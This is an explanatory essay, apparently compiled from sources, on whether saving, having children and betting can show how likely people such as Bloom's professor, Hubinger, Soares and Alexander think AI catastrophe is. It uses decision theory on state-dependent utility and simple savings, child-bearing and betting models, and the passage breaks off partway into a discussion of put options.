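# Can personal choices reveal how likely someone thinks AI catastrophe is?

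## What it takes to infer a belief from a choice

Some researchers and writers warn of AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably final loss caused by artificial intelligence. Many of them also state a credence, a number from 0 to 1 for how likely they think it is. A common reply is that they do not believe what they say, because they still pay into pensions, have children and refuse bets. This reply relies on what economists call revealed preference, which means inferring what a person wants, and by extension believes, from what they choose. Decision theorists have studied how far choices can reveal beliefs since the 1920s, and much of their work concerns the conditions under which the inference fails.

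The psychologist Paul Bloom describes hearing a computer science professor at a festival panel say there was a 99% chance that AI would make humanity extinct within ten years or so. Afterwards, Bloom asked him whether he was saving for his children's education or for retirement. The professor avoided the questions. Bloom granted that the matter was none of his business, but guessed that the professor did not want to admit that his view had no effect on how he lived.

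*No one truly believes in God ... or the Singularity* (2026), a post on a personal blog, extends the charge to everybody who gives such warnings: "none of the AI End-Time Doomers have actually changed their lives." Set out in steps, the inference runs like this:

1. A person states a credence in AI catastrophe by some date.
2. The person makes a certain choice, such as saving for retirement.
3. Someone who held that credence would not make that choice.
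4. So the person does not hold the credence.

The fourth step follows from the first three. But Bloom never established step 2, since the professor did not say what he did with his money. The blog post's "none" is also too strong. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) lists several people who gave up jobs at leading AI companies over safety, including Geoffrey Hinton at Google in 2023 and Daniel Kokotajlo at OpenAI in 2024. Most of the difficulty is in step 3, which is a claim about how someone who sincerely holds their stated credence behaves. Critics rarely argue for that claim.

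### Fixing the claim

Whether someone who expects an AI catastrophe would still save for a pension depends on which outcome they expect, by when, and with what credence, so a judge has to settle all three before looking at their pension. Bloom's professor was unusually clear on each. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on 9 September 2026 that AI "could kill all humans" and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." His outcome and period are nearly the same as the professor's, but his credence differs, and that changes what each man should do. If a 45-year-old with a credence of 0.15 in extinction within ten years stops saving, they have, by their own estimate, an 85% chance of reaching 55 with a gap in their pension savings. With a credence of 0.99, that chance is 1%.

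Details like these change easily when they are retold. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* kept Hubinger's "more than". The headline of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, dropped it, and the summary beneath added a condition, "without proper safeguards", that is not in Hubinger's post. Maxwell also reports that Hubinger considers current risks low. This affects the inference because a person who thinks most of the danger is some years off has less reason to change anything this year.

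Hubinger was replying to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic and had written that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon gave an outcome and a date, but didn't say how likely they think it is. "Could" is compatible with both 2% and 60%, so contributing to a pension can't disprove that someone holds this belief.

The professor's 99% is also far from typical. Smith cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of thousands of AI researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome was 5–10%, depending on the wording, and whose average was between 15% and 20%. An argument that is persuasive against the professor may have very little force against the median respondent.

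### From bets to credences

Frank Ramsey's "Truth and Probability" (1926) gave the classic account of how a choice could reveal a credence. When people choose under uncertainty, they are guided by how likely they think each outcome is and how much they would like it. An observer who knows how much they would like each outcome can therefore work out how likely they think it is. For example, if the most someone will pay for a ticket worth $100 if it rains tomorrow is $30, their credence in rain is 0.3. Bruno de Finetti reached a similar definition in 1937. *On rereading Savage* (2021) points out that both men had to assume that money is an objective measure of how much a person likes an outcome.

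Leonard Savage did without that assumption in 1954. He started only from a person's preferences among acts, where an act is a list of what the person gets in each possible state of the world. According to Gaifman and Liu's *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, his theorem shows that if the preferences obey certain postulates, they determine both a probability for each state and a utility for each consequence, and the person chooses as if maximising expected utility. To infer belief, we let someone choose which of two events a prize should depend on, and the event they pick is the one they think likelier. Repeating this with events of finely graded likelihood, such as a spinning wheel landing on sectors of different sizes, turns the ranking into numerical probabilities.

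This inference works only if the person would pick the same event whatever the prize, which Savage made one of his postulates. He also needed the person to value the prize equally in either event, which is roughly true for rain and sunshine.

### When money is worth more in one outcome than in another

It is not true of many things people care about. Marginal utility is how much one more unit of money is worth to a person in a given situation, and where the same money is worth more in one outcome than in another, economists speak of state-dependent utility. The effect on betting takes one line of algebra. Let *p* be a person's credence in some disaster, *m*₁ the marginal utility of money to them if it happens and *m*₀ if it does not. If *q* is the most they would pay for a ticket worth $1 in the disaster, then for small stakes

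*q* / (1 − *q*) = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [*m*₁ / *m*₀].

The left side is what an observer sees, and the right side is the odds the person assigns to the disaster, multiplied by the worth of money after the disaster relative to its usual worth. The price equals the credence only if *m*₁ equals *m*₀. Someone with a credence of 0.99, for whom money after the disaster would have a hundredth of its usual worth, would pay about 50 cents. Someone with a credence of 0.5, for whom money would keep its usual worth, would pay about the same. If money would be worth nothing after the disaster, the price is zero whether the credence is 0.01 or 0.99.

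The economist Robert Aumann put the problem to Leonard Savage in a letter of 8 January 1971, published in 1987 in a volume of Jacques Drèze's essays. In his example, a man's gravely ill wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her, and someone wants to learn the husband's credence in its success from how he bets. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (2015), Baccelli considers four ways the husband might take her death, fixing his true credence in advance and checking which credence Savage's method would yield.

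If a husband would become cautious with money after his wife's death, his bets can contradict each other. Suppose he thinks she is equally likely to survive or die in an operation, and he values a sum of money at its face value if she lives but at only its square root if she dies. For a $100 prize, he would rather bet on an event that has a one-in-ten chance overall and can happen only if she lives than on her death, but for a $9 prize he would rather bet on her death. If he would instead become ascetic and see money as a burden after her death, his bets would seem to show that he finds an impossible event likelier than her death. Both patterns violate Savage's postulates, so an observer at least has a warning that the bets may not reveal his beliefs.

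Nothing in the other two husbands' choices warns us that the method will get their beliefs wrong. Both think the operation is as likely to fail as to succeed. If his wife died, one would be downhearted and enjoy each dollar half as much, so by the formula above he would pay only 33 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the operation fails. The other would be so devastated that no winnings would matter to him. His choices satisfy all of Savage's postulates, yet the method assigns him a credence of zero in his wife's death.

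If AI catastrophe means extinction, it is the extreme version of the devastated husband's case, because nobody would be left to spend the winnings. An example from Baccelli is even closer to the problem of judging a public warning. An outsider asks a local expert who will win an election in a remote country. The expert expects a certain candidate to win, but thinks that result would be so disastrous that no payoff would then interest her. Someone who inferred her forecast from her bets instead of listening to her would get it wrong.

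More data of the same kind does not help. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives the general reason. Any credences that fit a person's choices can be replaced with others, none of them zero, and rescaling the utility in each state to compensate leaves every choice the same. Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, conclude that it is unclear which of the rival distributions, if any, represents the person's beliefs. According to Baccelli, only one inference remains valid: if a person cares which prize they get in some event, they give that event a credence above zero. Indifference supports no conclusion because, as Karni and Schmeidler (1980) had noted in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, the person may think the event impossible or may not care about prizes if it happens.

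A pension pays out only if its holder survives, so it avoids the worst of this. A contribution reveals how the credence in survival, multiplied by the value of money in old age, compares with the value of money now. Ignoring interest and the other parts of a proper model of saving, a credence of 0.2 in catastrophe means that a dollar in old age has to be worth 1.25 times a dollar today to justify saving it. At 0.99, it has to be worth 100 times as much. The first is an ordinary attitude to retirement and the second is hard to believe, so an observer can learn something about the professor from his pension, but cannot work out his credence from it.

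### Attempts to separate the two

Savage conceded to Aumann that the problem was serious but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along." He also proposed describing the prizes more fully, so that "$50 and she has died" and "$50 and she has lived" are different consequences. Baccelli objects that the method then needs preferences over impossible acts, such as one that delivers "$50 and she has lived" even if the operation kills her.

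Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, instead added to a person's real preferences a second set, contingent on a hypothetical probability for each state. The earlier working paper by Karni and Schmeidler gives the example of a football fan who can watch a match in an open stadium or at home on television. Before hearing the forecast, he decides to stay at home unless the chance of rain is under 10%. Because the probability is given, his own guess about the weather doesn't affect this decision, which shows only how much he minds getting wet. An observer who knows that can divide it out of his real choices to find his credence.

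Baccelli accepts that this works for the cautious, ascetic and downhearted husbands. For the devastated one, it can establish that he is indifferent because nothing would matter to him, but it leaves his credence undetermined. It also creates a problem for the critics' argument. Nobody can choose which set of beliefs to have, so the extra preferences are not choices, and in practice the observer has to ask about them. The critic turned to conduct because people can easily say things they don't believe, but interpreting that conduct now depends on what the person says money would mean to them.

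Some later proposals stay closer to behaviour. Dreze and Rustichini, in *State-dependent utility and decision theory*, survey work on people who can influence the event in question, and whose effort carries information that a bet does not. Someone who spends a career trying to prevent AI catastrophe is an example, although their effort also depends on how much good they think they can do. Tsakas suggests betting on a proxy. Suppose the patient may have received either an experimental drug or a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he recovered, she has no reason to care which it was, so her bets on the drug are free of the distortion, and her credence in his recovery can be worked out from them. But one of those bets must be made on the supposition that he stays paralysed, and money must still matter to her then. The method therefore looks promising for a milder disaster but meets the same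 obstacle as before for extinction. The theoretical question remains open, and Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, argues that a solution exists even where the person has no influence over the event.

### Weighing a choice as evidence

Even if we can't infer from a choice how likely someone thinks AI catastrophe is, the choice may still be evidence about whether they are sincere. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely an insincere person is to make the choice than a believer is. Saving for retirement is common among people who expect no catastrophe, but that alone doesn't make it a sign of pretence, because believers may save nearly as often.

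Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of people who do not hold the credence they state pay into a pension, and that 65% of people who sincerely state a credence of 0.2 do so too. A judge starts with even odds that a speaker who states 0.2 is sincere, then learns that the speaker pays into a pension. Among 100 sincere and 100 insincere speakers, 65 and 80 respectively would pay in, so the judge's credence that the speaker is sincere should fall from 50% to about 45% (65 out of 145). If the speaker instead states 0.99, and only 10% of people who really hold that credence would pay in, the judge's credence should fall to about 11% (10 out of 90), with the other figures unchanged.

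So Bloom's question was a fair one to ask this professor but a poor one to ask Hubinger. The result for the professor still depends on that 10%, which nobody has measured. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, a study of how people value income and length of life, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) warn that revealed preferences are not automatically better evidence than stated ones, and mention people who call life priceless but don't wear a seatbelt. If habit, an employer's automatic deductions or akrasia (acting against one's own judgement of what is best) kept 40% of real 99%-believers contributing, rather than 10%, the judge should be only 33% sure that the professor is sincere. The result also depends on how sure the judge was to begin with. A judge who was already 90% sure of the professor's sincerity, perhaps after knowing the professor for years, would end at 53% even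 with the original figures.

Choices such as paying into a pension, taking out a mortgage and paying school fees are weaker evidence together than they would be if they were independent, because a person who has settled into an ordinary middle-class life tends to make all of them. Five independent choices that each favoured insincerity as weakly as the 20%-believer's pension would lower the probability that someone is sincere from 50% to 26%.

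The same ratio applies to refusals to bet, which the economists Bryan Caplan and Tyler Cowen have emphasized. If a bet that pays out after extinction is worthless to both a believer and a pretender, both will turn it down, and their refusal should not change the judge's estimate.

Even strong evidence that someone is insincere does not show that they dismiss the risk of AI catastrophe. In these calculations, "insincere" covers everyone who does not hold the stated credence, including a professor who says 99% on stage but privately thinks 40%. His pension choices may help to show that he exaggerated, but he still believes that AI catastrophe is a serious possibility.

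## Saving, borrowing and having children: what a believer would do

To judge whether someone's pension is too large for their stated credence, critics need to know how large a pension a sincere believer would have. In a simple model of saving, believers would save about as much as everyone else at most of the credences people state.

Suppose a believer has one sum of money to spread over two periods, working life and old age. With credence *p*, a catastrophe comes between the two and makes whatever is left worthless. Assume logarithmic utility, which means that a 10% rise in spending adds the same amount of well-being whether the person is rich or poor. If they save a share *s* of the money, their expected utility is

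ln(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*) ln(*s*).

This is highest when moving one more dollar into old age would gain exactly as much as it costs, so that 1/(1 − *s*) = (1 − *p*)/*s*. Solving for *s* gives

*s* = (1 − *p*) / (2 − *p*).

With logarithmic utility, the interest rate does not affect how much a person saves, because its two effects cancel. A higher rate lets each saved dollar buy more later, but it also lets the saver reach the same standard of living by saving less.

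Credences over different periods are easier to compare as annual hazards. An annual hazard is the constant yearly rate of catastrophe that would produce the stated credence over its period. For a credence *p* over ten years, the hazard is −ln(1 − *p*)/10.

| Credence over ten years | Annual hazard | Chance of catastrophe in the first year | Share saved | Extra money needed to make up for saving 50% anyway |
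|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 1.0% | 47% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 2.2% | 2.2% | 44% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 6.7% | 33% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 23% | 21% | 9% | 47% |
| 0.99 | 46% | 37% | 1% | 89% |

The second and third columns separate at high credences because the hazard applies continuously to a shrinking chance of survival. The last column shows how much a believer loses by ignoring their own credence. At 0.2, a believer who never changes their pension loses a trivial amount. At 0.99, the figure Bloom's professor gave, they would need almost twice as much money to be as well off as if they had planned around their credence.

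Savings also can't distinguish a believer with *p* = 0.2 from someone who has never heard of AI risk but is a little impatient. If the impatient person values well-being in old age at 0.8 of well-being now, they maximise ln(1 − *s*) + 0.8 ln(*s*), as the believer does, and both save 44%.

The assumption of logarithmic utility also favors the critic. If doubling someone's spending cut the value of another dollar to a quarter, rather than to a half as logarithmic utility implies, they would save 41% at a credence of 0.5 and 24% at 0.9.

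A ten-year credence does not determine what someone expects over the thirty years before they retire. If an annual hazard of 2.2% continued for three decades, the chance of survival would be 51% and the share saved 34%. But the hazard could change over time. In one scenario in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), it rises with the logarithm of consumption, so it climbs steadily as the economy grows and extinction is eventually certain.

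Surveys about nuclear war, a milder outcome than extinction, give some idea of whether such fears affect saving. In Gallup polls at the end of 1983, 52% of Americans put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or higher. Russett and Slemrod (1992), in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, used telephone surveys from 1990 and found that people who reported more fear of nuclear war were less likely to save, even after controlling for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics.

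The size of the effect is less certain. *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* compares twenty OECD countries in 1981–84. The private saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower for a 10% rise in the fraction of people who thought a world war was likely. If a 10% rise means ten more people in every hundred, and only those ten changed their behaviour, each would have to cut their saving by about 41% of their income. That is hard to believe, so something else about the more fearful countries probably explains part of the difference.

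### Planning for the futures in which one survives

In card games, to "play to your outs" means to play as though the one card that can save you is coming, because if it doesn't come, nothing you do matters. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends this attitude to people who think AI catastrophe is likely.

For pensions, the reasoning is half right. A pension matters only in futures where its holder is alive. But the holder could instead spend the money today, which counts in every future, so *p* stays in the formula.

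Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the world will end tomorrow. A buyer offers them $1 million today for their $1.5 million house, which they would hand over the day after tomorrow. They should refuse unless they can spend the money on something extraordinary or on reducing the danger. If the world survives, they will be $500,000 poorer, and if it ends, they will have gained only what $1 million can add to a single day. The deal has an expected profit of $250,000, since there is a 50% chance they never give up the house, but that figure doesn't account for how little time they might have to use the money.

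A commenter on the LessWrong post that discusses "playing to your outs" objects that card players know which cards would save them, but people in real life don't know their outs. Savers have a similar problem, because a dollar could be worth very different amounts in different futures with advanced AI. They can hedge by making choices that would turn out tolerably in several possible futures.

For example, a saver might give 20% to catastrophe, 30% to abundance, in which AI makes nearly everything cheap, and 50% to a future in which people survive but lose their wages to AI. A retirement dollar would be worth nothing after a catastrophe. In abundance it might be worth 0.3 times its normal value, since everyone would already be comfortable, and without wages it might be worth 1.5 times. The reason to save is then

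0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.84

of normal. With weights of 20%, 10% and 70%, it is 1.08. Putting these numbers into the two-period model in place of 1 − *p* gives savings of 46% and 52%. So two people with the same credence in catastrophe can differ in the direction of their response, one saving less than a person who ignores AI and the other saving more. With these values, the direction changes when the weight on abundance passes about 17%.

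Economists disagree too. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that the prospect of either explosive growth or extinction should raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) explains that people who expect to be much richer want to borrow now, and people who expect to die want to spend what they have.

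Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, adds competition between households. AI replaces all human labour in the model, and households that own more capital when this happens get a larger share of what the AI earns. Each household therefore saves more to get ahead of the others, but none succeeds because they all do the same. One-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without the competition, because anyone who lends money instead of buying capital gives up a claim on AI labour. Maresca leaves out extinction and assumes the rule for dividing up AI labour, so the numbers are not a forecast for believers. The model does show why someone who expects AI to transform the economy might save much more than usual.

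### When a believer cannot settle on a number

Few people can confidently say how likely abundance is, compared with lost wages, if they survive. For a saver who has no idea and whose credence in catastrophe is 0.2, the reason to save could be anywhere from 0.24 to 1.2 times normal. This is deep uncertainty, in which a person does not know the probabilities, or even the full list of outcomes, well enough to settle on one number. Continuing with an ordinary pension is a reasonable response, but deep uncertainty does not justify it for every believer. With the same values for a dollar, the reason to save is weaker than normal at any credence in catastrophe above one third, however likely abundance or lost wages may be, and at a credence of 0.99 it is at most 0.015 times normal.

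A person's credence in catastrophe may be vague. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, said in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) that if forced to give an estimate he would say "probably around 33%", but that he went back and forth more than he could justify. Some philosophers represent such a state of mind with a credence interval, the range of probabilities the person isn't willing to rule out.

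Someone with a wide probability interval may refuse both sides of a bet. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if AI causes a disaster that kills a million people by 2035. (The example isn't extinction because nobody would be left to collect.) A person whose interval runs from 0.1 to 0.5 can be confident of a good deal only if they buy the ticket for less than 10 cents or sell it for more than 50 cents. At 30 cents they would do neither, whereas someone with a single credence of 0.33 would buy.

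A well-known objection to this policy is that it can lead someone to turn down a certain profit. Suppose a bookmaker offers this person the ticket for 30 cents, then a second ticket, for 60 cents, that pays $1 if the disaster does not happen. They refuse the first because their credence in the disaster might be as low as 0.1, and the second because their credence that it won't happen might be as low as 0.5. Buying both would have cost 90 cents and paid $1 whatever happened. They could avoid this loss of 10 cents by considering both offers together, but only if they knew the second was coming. Despite this drawback, people who follow the policy can be perfectly sincere, but they owe their audience the whole interval. Someone who announces a flat 33% while privately unable to rule out 10% or 50% is giving a false impression of precision.

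### What believers advise and what they do

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thinks that if anyone builds artificial general intelligence reasonably soon, it is very likely to wipe out everything of value. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, he nevertheless advises readers to keep saving most of what they otherwise would for retirement, because a normal future could still happen and being unprepared for it causes stress today. He prefers to call this building up assets, since money could also be very useful in some of the stranger futures. He agrees that one should check whether people who say the world is definitely about to end act on that belief, but he thinks the check easily becomes a "gotcha" when someone says only that the world might end and that they don't know when.

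Mowshowitz also argues that living as if there were no tomorrow stops being fun after a few weeks or months. A simple calculation supports him. Suppose a person with $5 million plans to spend $100,000 a year for fifty years, then learns that there is a 50% chance the world will end in five years. With logarithmic utility and no interest, their best plan is to spend about $182,000 a year for the first five years and $91,000 a year after that. Their spending nearly doubles at first, but they benefit only as much as they would from spending 3% more in every year of the original plan.

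Borrowing is even less attractive, though Caplan says believers should do it heavily. For someone who would repay only if the world survives, believing there is a 20% chance of catastrophe within ten years raises the highest interest rate worth paying by about 2 percentage points a year. A 50% chance raises it by about 7. Unsecured loans often cost more than that. Mowshowitz points out that someone who borrows money due in 2033 has to keep enough to repay it in case the world survives until then, though he makes an exception for mortgages, which are cheap.

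Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky add in *What does it do to your daily life to believe all of this?* that no bank would make the loan if the borrowers were honest about their plans, and that they themselves would not lie to get one. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky founded in 2000.

A pension contribution can also be a smaller commitment than it looks. If an employer matches each dollar an employee pays in, contributing is worthwhile at any credence in catastrophe up to 0.5, even if a dollar in old age is worth no more than a dollar now. In the United States, retirement accounts also protect savings from many creditors, and savers can usually withdraw the money early by paying income tax and a 10% penalty.

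The type of account matters for people who expect to need the money soon. Savers fund a Roth account with money they have already paid tax on. If someone in the top federal bracket withdraws the growth early, they can lose 47% of it, compared with 23.8% in an ordinary investment account. So a critic might learn more from the kind of account a believer chooses than from whether they have one.

One rule of thumb is to estimate the chance that transformative AI will *not* arrive before you retire, and to save that percentage of what you would normally save. The rule is easy to use, but it assumes savings are useless in every future with transformative AI, including those in which people survive but lose their wages. Even when money would be useless, the rule cuts saving too much. For someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, it cuts saving by a fifth, whereas the cut in the two-period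 model is a ninth.

Some prominent believers do not save at all. In Wilkins (2026), *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement*, Soares puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years above 50% and says he has not paid into his retirement account for a decade. In the headline, he is "So Sure We're All Going to Die", but he also says he doesn't think it is inevitable. Under the model, someone with a credence of 0.5 should still save a third of their money.

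Soares and Yudkowsky say that their investments and other outside factors would leave them financially fine if they retired tomorrow and the world lasted into their old age, so whether they pay into a pension "isn't very informative". They are right, and neither paying into a pension nor declining to is good evidence of whether a believer is sincere. Soares also took a two-thirds pay cut when he left the tech industry in 2014, which would have led many people to save less whatever they thought about AI.

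In *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, gave a different reason. He expects everything to be automated by the time he could draw on a pension, if people are still around. His choice therefore reflects how likely he thinks both abundance and catastrophe are.

Tobes (2024), in *"No-one in my org puts money in their pension"*, recalls meeting an AI alignment researcher at a party in 2022 who said that nobody at his workplace took more than the minimum pension. This account is second-hand and from memory, and the title goes further than the remark, which allows for a minimum pension. Tobes also describes a 2023 event at which people marked their views on a chart. Most clustered around a 25% chance of catastrophe in about twenty years, but several put the chance of everyone dying at around 75% in about seven. These views imply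 annual hazards of 1.4% and 20%.

### Whether to have children

Savings are useless to someone who dies before spending them, but a child who dies at ten has still had ten years of life. A believer's decision to have children therefore depends on whether they think a short life is worth having, as well as on how likely they think catastrophe is.

Let *F* be how good a full life would be for the child, and *S* how good a life cut short by catastrophe would be. Parents who consider only the child's interests would have the child if (1 − *p*)*F* + *pS* is above zero, where *p* is their credence in catastrophe. If *S* is positive, they would go ahead even if they were certain of catastrophe. If *S* is negative, they would go ahead only if *p* is below *F*/(*F* − *S*). This limit is 0.5 for parents who think a short life would be as bad as a full life is good, and about 0.91 for those who think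 it would be a tenth as bad.

Julia Wise, in *Raising children on the eve of AI*, thinks *S* is positive. It is clear to her that a reasonably happy person is better off living and dying early than never being born. She thinks most children are having a pretty good time from about the age of one, and that another 5, 10 or 20 years would be very worthwhile for her own children. Her older children told her they were glad to be alive even if humanity doesn't last much longer. That is weak evidence, and Wise admits there is little good data on children's happiness. Mowshowitz agrees with her conclusion and says he would much rather exist for a while than never exist.

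Others object that nobody would deliberately conceive a child they knew would die of cancer at ten. A common reply is that a child with cancer dies while their friends live on, whereas in an extinction everyone dies together. This addresses the concern that the child gets less than others do, but the child still loses most of a life. Some prospective parents also worry that a happy childhood depends on hope for the future. That seems wrong for toddlers, who enjoy games and books without thinking about the future, but more plausible for teenagers.

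If the annual hazard stayed constant, parents who see a 10% chance of AI catastrophe within ten years would give a child born today an 83% chance of reaching 18. That falls to 67% for parents who put the ten-year risk at 20%, and to 29% for those who put it at 50%. Parents in earlier centuries faced similar odds and still had children, but they had much less choice, and a couple with six children could expect some of them to survive, whereas an AI catastrophe would kill all six.

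Wise's argument assumes that the worst outcome is death. She says she has not properly thought through dystopia or torture, and advises anyone undecided to think about them more. For a believer who takes such futures seriously, even a small chance of a terrible life could outweigh everything else.

Parents' own interests matter too. The hardest years of raising a child come first, so someone who expects catastrophe within two years has a reason to put off having children even if they think a short life would be worth living for the child. People who work on reducing the danger may also decide they can't spare the time to raise children, though Mowshowitz thinks this is a good reason for only a handful of people.

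An observer can easily miss how a believer's family life has changed. Wise's children go to school, partly because she doesn't want to leave them unprepared for a fairly normal future if she turns out to be wrong. She also tries to live as though life might be short, by traveling more, even when the children miss school for it, and by doing more of what they enjoy.

Alexander became a father even though he thought AI catastrophe had a substantial chance of happening. *In The Long Run, We're All Dad* describes him visiting a fertility clinic in February 2023 and imagining that he might have an amazing child, only for the world to end in 2027. The next month he published his estimate that the chance of catastrophe was 33%, and his twins were born that December.

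In *My AI Opinions*, from June 2026, Alexander gave a 20% chance that the first AIs humans can no longer stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't, he saw a 30% chance of some other permanent loss, such as a lasting tyranny or the aftermath of a nuclear war. The combined chance of either outcome is 44%. In the scenario he considers most likely, AI passes the point of no return around the late 2030s or early 2040s, when the twins will be in their teens. A critic who cites the twins as evidence that he doesn't believe his own numbers would have to show that he thinks a life that ends before adulthood is worse than no life at all.

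## Bets and market positions as tests of belief

Since a bet that pays out after extinction is worthless to believers and pretenders alike, Caplan's remedy is for the optimist to pay first.

### When the optimist pays first

In January 2017 Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100. In return, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI ends the world before 1 January 2030. Because Caplan paid in advance, Yudkowsky can spend the money before the world ends if he is right. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), the world has ended only if no biological humans are left on the Earth's surface.

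Nobody else took the offer for nine years. Then Caplan (2026) announced in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that he had paid Greg Colburn $250 in return for $500, again adjusted for inflation and due on the same date. He thinks this is a much better deal for him than the earlier bet, because he will double his money in less than four years. He adds that believers should like their side better too, since AI has advanced faster than most people expected.

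To see what accepting such a bet reveals, suppose the pessimist has no savings and no other way to borrow. Let *p* be their credence that the catastrophe comes before the repayment date, *T* the number of years until then, and *r* the yearly rate at which they discount future money out of plain impatience. They should accept if

250 > (1 − *p*) × 500 / (1 + *r*)^*T*,

which is the same as

*p* > 1 − (1 + *r*)^*T* / 2.

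Over four years, the threshold is about 46% if *r* is 2% and 27% if *r* is 10%. It reaches zero when *r* is 19%, so a very impatient person should accept even with no fear of AI. The 2017 bet reveals even less, because it runs for thirteen years. Its threshold is 35% for someone who discounts at 2%, and anyone who discounts at more than 5.5% should take it whatever they think about AI. Caplan calls it primarily a bet that real interest rates stay below 5.5%, the rate at which his $100 would have doubled anyway. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan.

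A believer in AI catastrophe might be offered money now if they agree to repay double, adjusted for inflation, in four years if the world survives. This bet fails as a test of belief for anyone who has savings or cheaper credit, because the repayment amounts to interest of about 19% a year above inflation. Suppose a believer wants an extra $250 to spend before the end. If they take the bet and the world survives, they owe $500. If they borrow at 10% above inflation, they owe $366. If they use savings that would have earned 5%, they are $304 poorer. If the world ends, all three choices leave them equally well off. The bet is therefore never the best choice, and they should refuse it whether they think the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 99%.

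The remaining believers have already spent their savings and run out of credit, so an optimist has little reason to expect repayment from them. A believer could reassure the optimist by setting aside $500, but since they would receive only $250 in return, they would have less to spend before the catastrophe than without the bet. There might also be little time left to spend the money, and little worth buying.

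Colburn is almost certainly the Greg Colbourn who had already accepted a much larger bet. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) describes paying €10,000 for the promise of €20,000, adjusted for inflation, in January 2028 if Colbourn or any of his heirs are still alive. The money went straight to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. The terms amount to a loan at about 21% a year above inflation, and several commenters told Colbourn that he could borrow on better terms elsewhere. He replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income, and that loans against his cryptocurrency cost about 10% and might rise above 15%. At 15%, he would still have owed only about €16,700 in January 2028, less than the €20,000 he agreed to pay Grilo before inflation.

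But Colbourn had other reasons to accept. He wanted to show publicly that he was serious, and he thought €10,000 would do far more for PauseAI in 2024 than twice as much in 2028. He also expected his investments to more than double if the world survived. The bet is some evidence that he is sincere, since few people would risk €20,000 for publicity if they were pretending. It doesn't reveal how likely he thinks catastrophe is, because someone half as worried but equally keen on PauseAI might have accepted it too.

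Yudkowsky had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars in 2016, while Caplan had a perfect record, so he asked Caplan to bet on the world's survival, hoping that Caplan would win again. In the comments under Caplan's post, Yudkowsky stressed that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance".

Caplan ends his 2026 post by saying that he has never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be "massively borrowing" to enjoy their final years, and that people who took their pessimism seriously obviously would. Believers with savings should spend those first. For those without savings, how much to borrow depends heavily on their credence. Suppose a person earns the same amount in the four years before a possible catastrophe and, if the world survives, in the four years after it. They can borrow at 10% above inflation and have the same logarithmic utility as in the earlier saving model.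 At a credence of 0.2, they should borrow nothing. At 0.5, they should borrow about six months' income, which would benefit them only as much as spending 1.7% more during the first four years. At 0.99, they should borrow more than two and a half years' income, if they can find a lender. Caplan's claim is therefore right for Bloom's professor but wrong for someone with a credence near Hubinger's.

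Someone can also expect enormous change soon and still avoid debt. *AI Tweets* (2026), an August blog post, gives AI "a very real chance of getting us all killed" and advises most people to plan for one to three more years of productive work. It also advises against living in a way that would leave them destitute if things take longer.

Believers could instead bet on an event that makes survival more likely, such as a treaty limiting AI, because they would then be paid in a future where they expect to be alive. Suppose a believer thinks a treaty is 20% likely, and puts their chance of survival at 80% with one and 40% without. Their overall chance of survival is then 48%, including a 16% chance that there is a treaty and they survive. If they would otherwise save the money for later, they should pay up to 33 cents (0.16/0.48) for a ticket worth $1 if governments sign the treaty. From that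 price, an observer could infer that the believer thinks a treaty would help a great deal, but only if the observer knew about the 20% estimate. Otherwise, the observer would overestimate how likely the believer thinks a treaty is.

### Put options and visible warnings

Cowen argued in a 2024 Marginal Revolution post, *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument*, that investors who expect an AI catastrophe could profit from signs of deterioration before it happens. He said that anyone who denies that markets would fall at least partly in advance is predicting that their own arguments will never persuade any more investors.

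The dispute resumed in August 2026. The science writer Tom Chivers objected that betting against the market would be a terrible idea because he expects AI to boost the economy enormously. He also sees a smaller risk that AI kills everyone, but the bet would be pointless in that case.

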